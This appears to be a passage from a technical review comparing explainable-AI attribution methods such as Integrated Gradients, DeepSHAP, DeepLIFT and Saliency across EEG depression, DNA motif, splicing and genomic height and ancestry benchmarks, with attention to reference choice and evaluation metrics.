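The EEG study of depression, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, evaluates attributions by their agreement across methods and with earlier research, because nobody knows the correct attributions. It used recordings from 140 people, half of them with major depression. The network took two-second segments from 19 electrodes as input and classified 91% of people correctly. The study trained five networks, each tested on a different fifth of the people. For each network, it drew 40 random segments from the training data as DeepSHAP's references.

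Every segment explained for a given network shares the same 40 references, so the noise from choosing them does not average out over thousands of segments. Only averaging over the five networks reduces it. Yuan and colleagues' ranking of 21 hospital variables was still unstable with 100 references, so 40 may be too few to rank 19 electrodes reliably.

The study ran IG with 100 steps and two references, all zeros and random noise, and the choice of reference changed IG's electrode rankings little. It compared the methods using Kendall's tau, which is the share of electrode pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.93 between IG and Grad-CAM, and 0.89 between IG and a test that scrambles one electrode's signal at a time. DeepSHAP's tau with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44, so it ordered roughly 30% of the pairs differently.

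IG's agreement with Grad-CAM is weak evidence for either method. Grad-CAM cannot separate the electrodes well, so the study supplemented it with input times gradient, which is close to what IG computes from a zero reference. IG's agreement with the scrambling test is better evidence, because that test directly measures changes in the output.

The study attributes DeepSHAP's different rankings to its basis in Shapley values, but the references could also be responsible. The choice of segments may matter too, since the study describes IG's 4,000 segments as true positives and DeepSHAP's simply as test segments. DeepSHAP also spread its attributions most evenly over the electrodes, with a Gini coefficient of 0.185 against 0.226 for IG. (The study wrongly interprets the lower figure as a sign of concentration.) A little noise is enough to reorder electrodes with similar scores.

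Despite the low correlation, both methods gave high scores to several of the same electrodes on the right side of the head. The study finds this broadly consistent with earlier research on depression. That makes the explanations plausible, but many different rankings would also match some earlier studies, which have reported changes in several frequency bands and in both frontal and posterior regions without agreeing on a definite marker.

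### Planted motifs in DNA

Genomics allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant known motifs in artificial DNA. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, did this in a way that preserves some of the complexity of real genomes:

1. They took 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one of five human cell lines, and used software to find the motifs in them.
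2. They shuffled each stretch to destroy any motifs the software had missed, then put the known motifs back in their original positions.
3. They made the inaccessible examples in a similar way, with motifs from DNA that is accessible only in other cells.

Both groups contain motifs, so a network has to learn which positions and combinations matter. Prakash and colleagues adapted two existing networks, Beluga and Basset, to each cell line. They explained 10,000 sequences per cell line and scored each method by how well the size of its attributions distinguished letters inside motifs from letters outside them.

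In this comparison, DeepSHAP and IG both used 20 shuffled copies of each sequence as references. DeepSHAP, labelled "DeepLIFT with shuffled references" in the paper, tended to score best of the methods. IG sometimes scored below gradient times input. Running IG with 10 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference, so too few steps probably didn't cause its low scores. Shrikumar and Kundaje also helped invent DeepLIFT, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

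Prakash and colleagues suspect that the problem with IG is its straight-line path from the reference to the input. Halfway between an A and a G, the network receives half of each letter, a kind of input it never saw in training. They found that the logit did not change smoothly along the path from its reference value to its input value, and sometimes moved further from the input value. DeepSHAP does not run the network on these blended inputs.

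The RNA-splicing study by Jha and colleagues suggests that the choice of reference can matter more than the shape of the path. They tested which of 781 groups of features had significant attributions for splicing in the brain. With a straight path, IG found no significant groups when the reference was all zeros and 621 when it was typical exons that every tissue keeps. Curved paths from the same exons gave similar numbers.

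Jha and colleagues also checked how strongly each method's top features overlapped with known regulators of splicing, since finding more significant features is not necessarily better. IG with the typical exons did better than Deep SHAP on this test. With a reference decoded from the zero point of an autoencoder, IG and Deep SHAP were about level. The test shows whether a method recovers known regulators, but it penalizes correct discoveries that are not yet known. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation cannot directly count false positives or false negatives.

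### Genetic variants behind height and ancestry

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, tested attributions on a much larger input. Their networks predicted height from more than half a million genetic variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. The data came from about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They ran DeepLIFT, IG, GradientSHAP and the plain gradient, which they call Saliency, but not DeepSHAP. For every method that needs a reference, they used the most common genotype at each variant.

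They measured three things:

- Recall is the share of planted variants that a method ranks in its top 1%. Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants, 100 for each of four kinds of link to height. Additive variants have an effect that grows with each copy, dominant ones need only one copy and recessive ones need two. The effect of an interacting variant depends on a partner.
- Precision uses decoys, which are real variants with the participants shuffled so that they carry no information about height. It equals 1 minus the number of decoys in the top 1% divided by the number of real variants there. With 80 real variants and 20 decoys, precision is 0.75.
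- Variability is the standard deviation of a variant's score over ten separately trained networks, divided by its mean. The table gives the median over all variants.

Reynolds and Pan also ran each method with smoothing, which averages attributions over several noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Recall, additive | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Recall, interacting | Precision | Variability |
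|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.916 | 0.383 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.768 | 0.456 |
| IG | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.768 | 0.457 |
| DeepLIFT, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.851 | 0.426 |
| IG, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.849 | 0.430 |

DeepLIFT and IG gave practically identical results, as expected from two similar algorithms with the same reference, and GradientSHAP's results were almost the same. Saliency had the best combined score, 0.66. DeepLIFT and IG scored 0.53 without smoothing and 0.64 with it.

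The reference probably explains much of Saliency's lead. Only 10% to 14% of participants carried any given dominant variant. The rest matched the reference, so DeepLIFT and IG gave them an attribution of exactly zero, which pulled down the variant's average. Saliency does not multiply by the difference from a reference, so it does not produce these zeros. Smoothing moves every participant slightly off the reference, which would explain why it helped DeepLIFT and IG so much and left Saliency's recall almost unchanged. The low averages are reasonable as measures of contribution to the average prediction, which is small for a variant that few people carry, but they are a poor guide to which variants matter to carriers.

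Saliency came last in a study of genetic ancestry. Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026), in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, trained networks to assign people to one of 24 populations from 229,986 variants. In a removal test for each person, they scrambled the top-ranked variants first and measured the area under the network's accuracy curve, where lower is better. IG scored 0.036, DeepLIFT 0.039 and Saliency 0.201, while scrambling in random order gave 0.481. The gap between IG and DeepLIFT is smaller than their standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.008.

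Reynolds and Pan looked for variants that matter across a population, while Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues looked for those that determine one person's result. IG and DeepLIFT help with the second task because they account for how that person's genotype differs from the reference.

Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues also tested whether using many references helps. DeepLIFT scored 0.039 with the average genotype as its only reference. With 96 randomly chosen people as references, which makes the method DeepSHAP, it scored 0.040, so the extra references brought no improvement here. Each single reference did best when the test replaced variants with values from that same reference, the same bias that affects removal tests on images.

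### Errors of the model and errors of the attribution

If a network learns only 20 of 100 planted interactions, an attribution method that identifies exactly those 20 has a recall of 0.20 even though it made no mistake. This may explain Reynolds and Pan's results, since every method found 20 or 21 of the 100 interacting variants. The methods could also all be missing the same interactions even though the network learned them. One way to check is to change both variants of a pair in the input and see whether the predicted height responds as the planted interaction requires. If it does not, the network has failed to learn the interaction.

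The same problem affects the planted motifs. Across all methods, Prakash and colleagues got their best explanations from the Beluga networks, which also predicted accessibility better than the Basset networks. A method's score therefore depends partly on the network it explains. Mutating one letter at a time, which measures the network's response directly, scored slightly below DeepSHAP. Prakash and colleagues suggest that single mutations may miss letters whose loss the rest of the motif can make up for, or that the network may correctly ignore some motifs because they lack the surrounding context they need to work. If the network does ignore those motifs, DeepSHAP's score would include credit for letters that the network does not use.

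Attributions can also be right about the model when they look wrong to a biologist. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues compared their attributions with F_ST, a standard measure of how much a variant's frequency differs between populations. The ten variants with the highest attributions were all in the top 7% by F_ST, so the network seems to rely on real population differences. But attributions for earlier versions of the network trained on a different dataset had highlighted variants with implausible differences between populations. Those differences came from inconsistencies in the genetic data that had passed the usual quality checks. The earlier attributions would have failed a test of agreement with known biology, but they correctly identified what the network was using and helped persuade the researchers to switch to better data.
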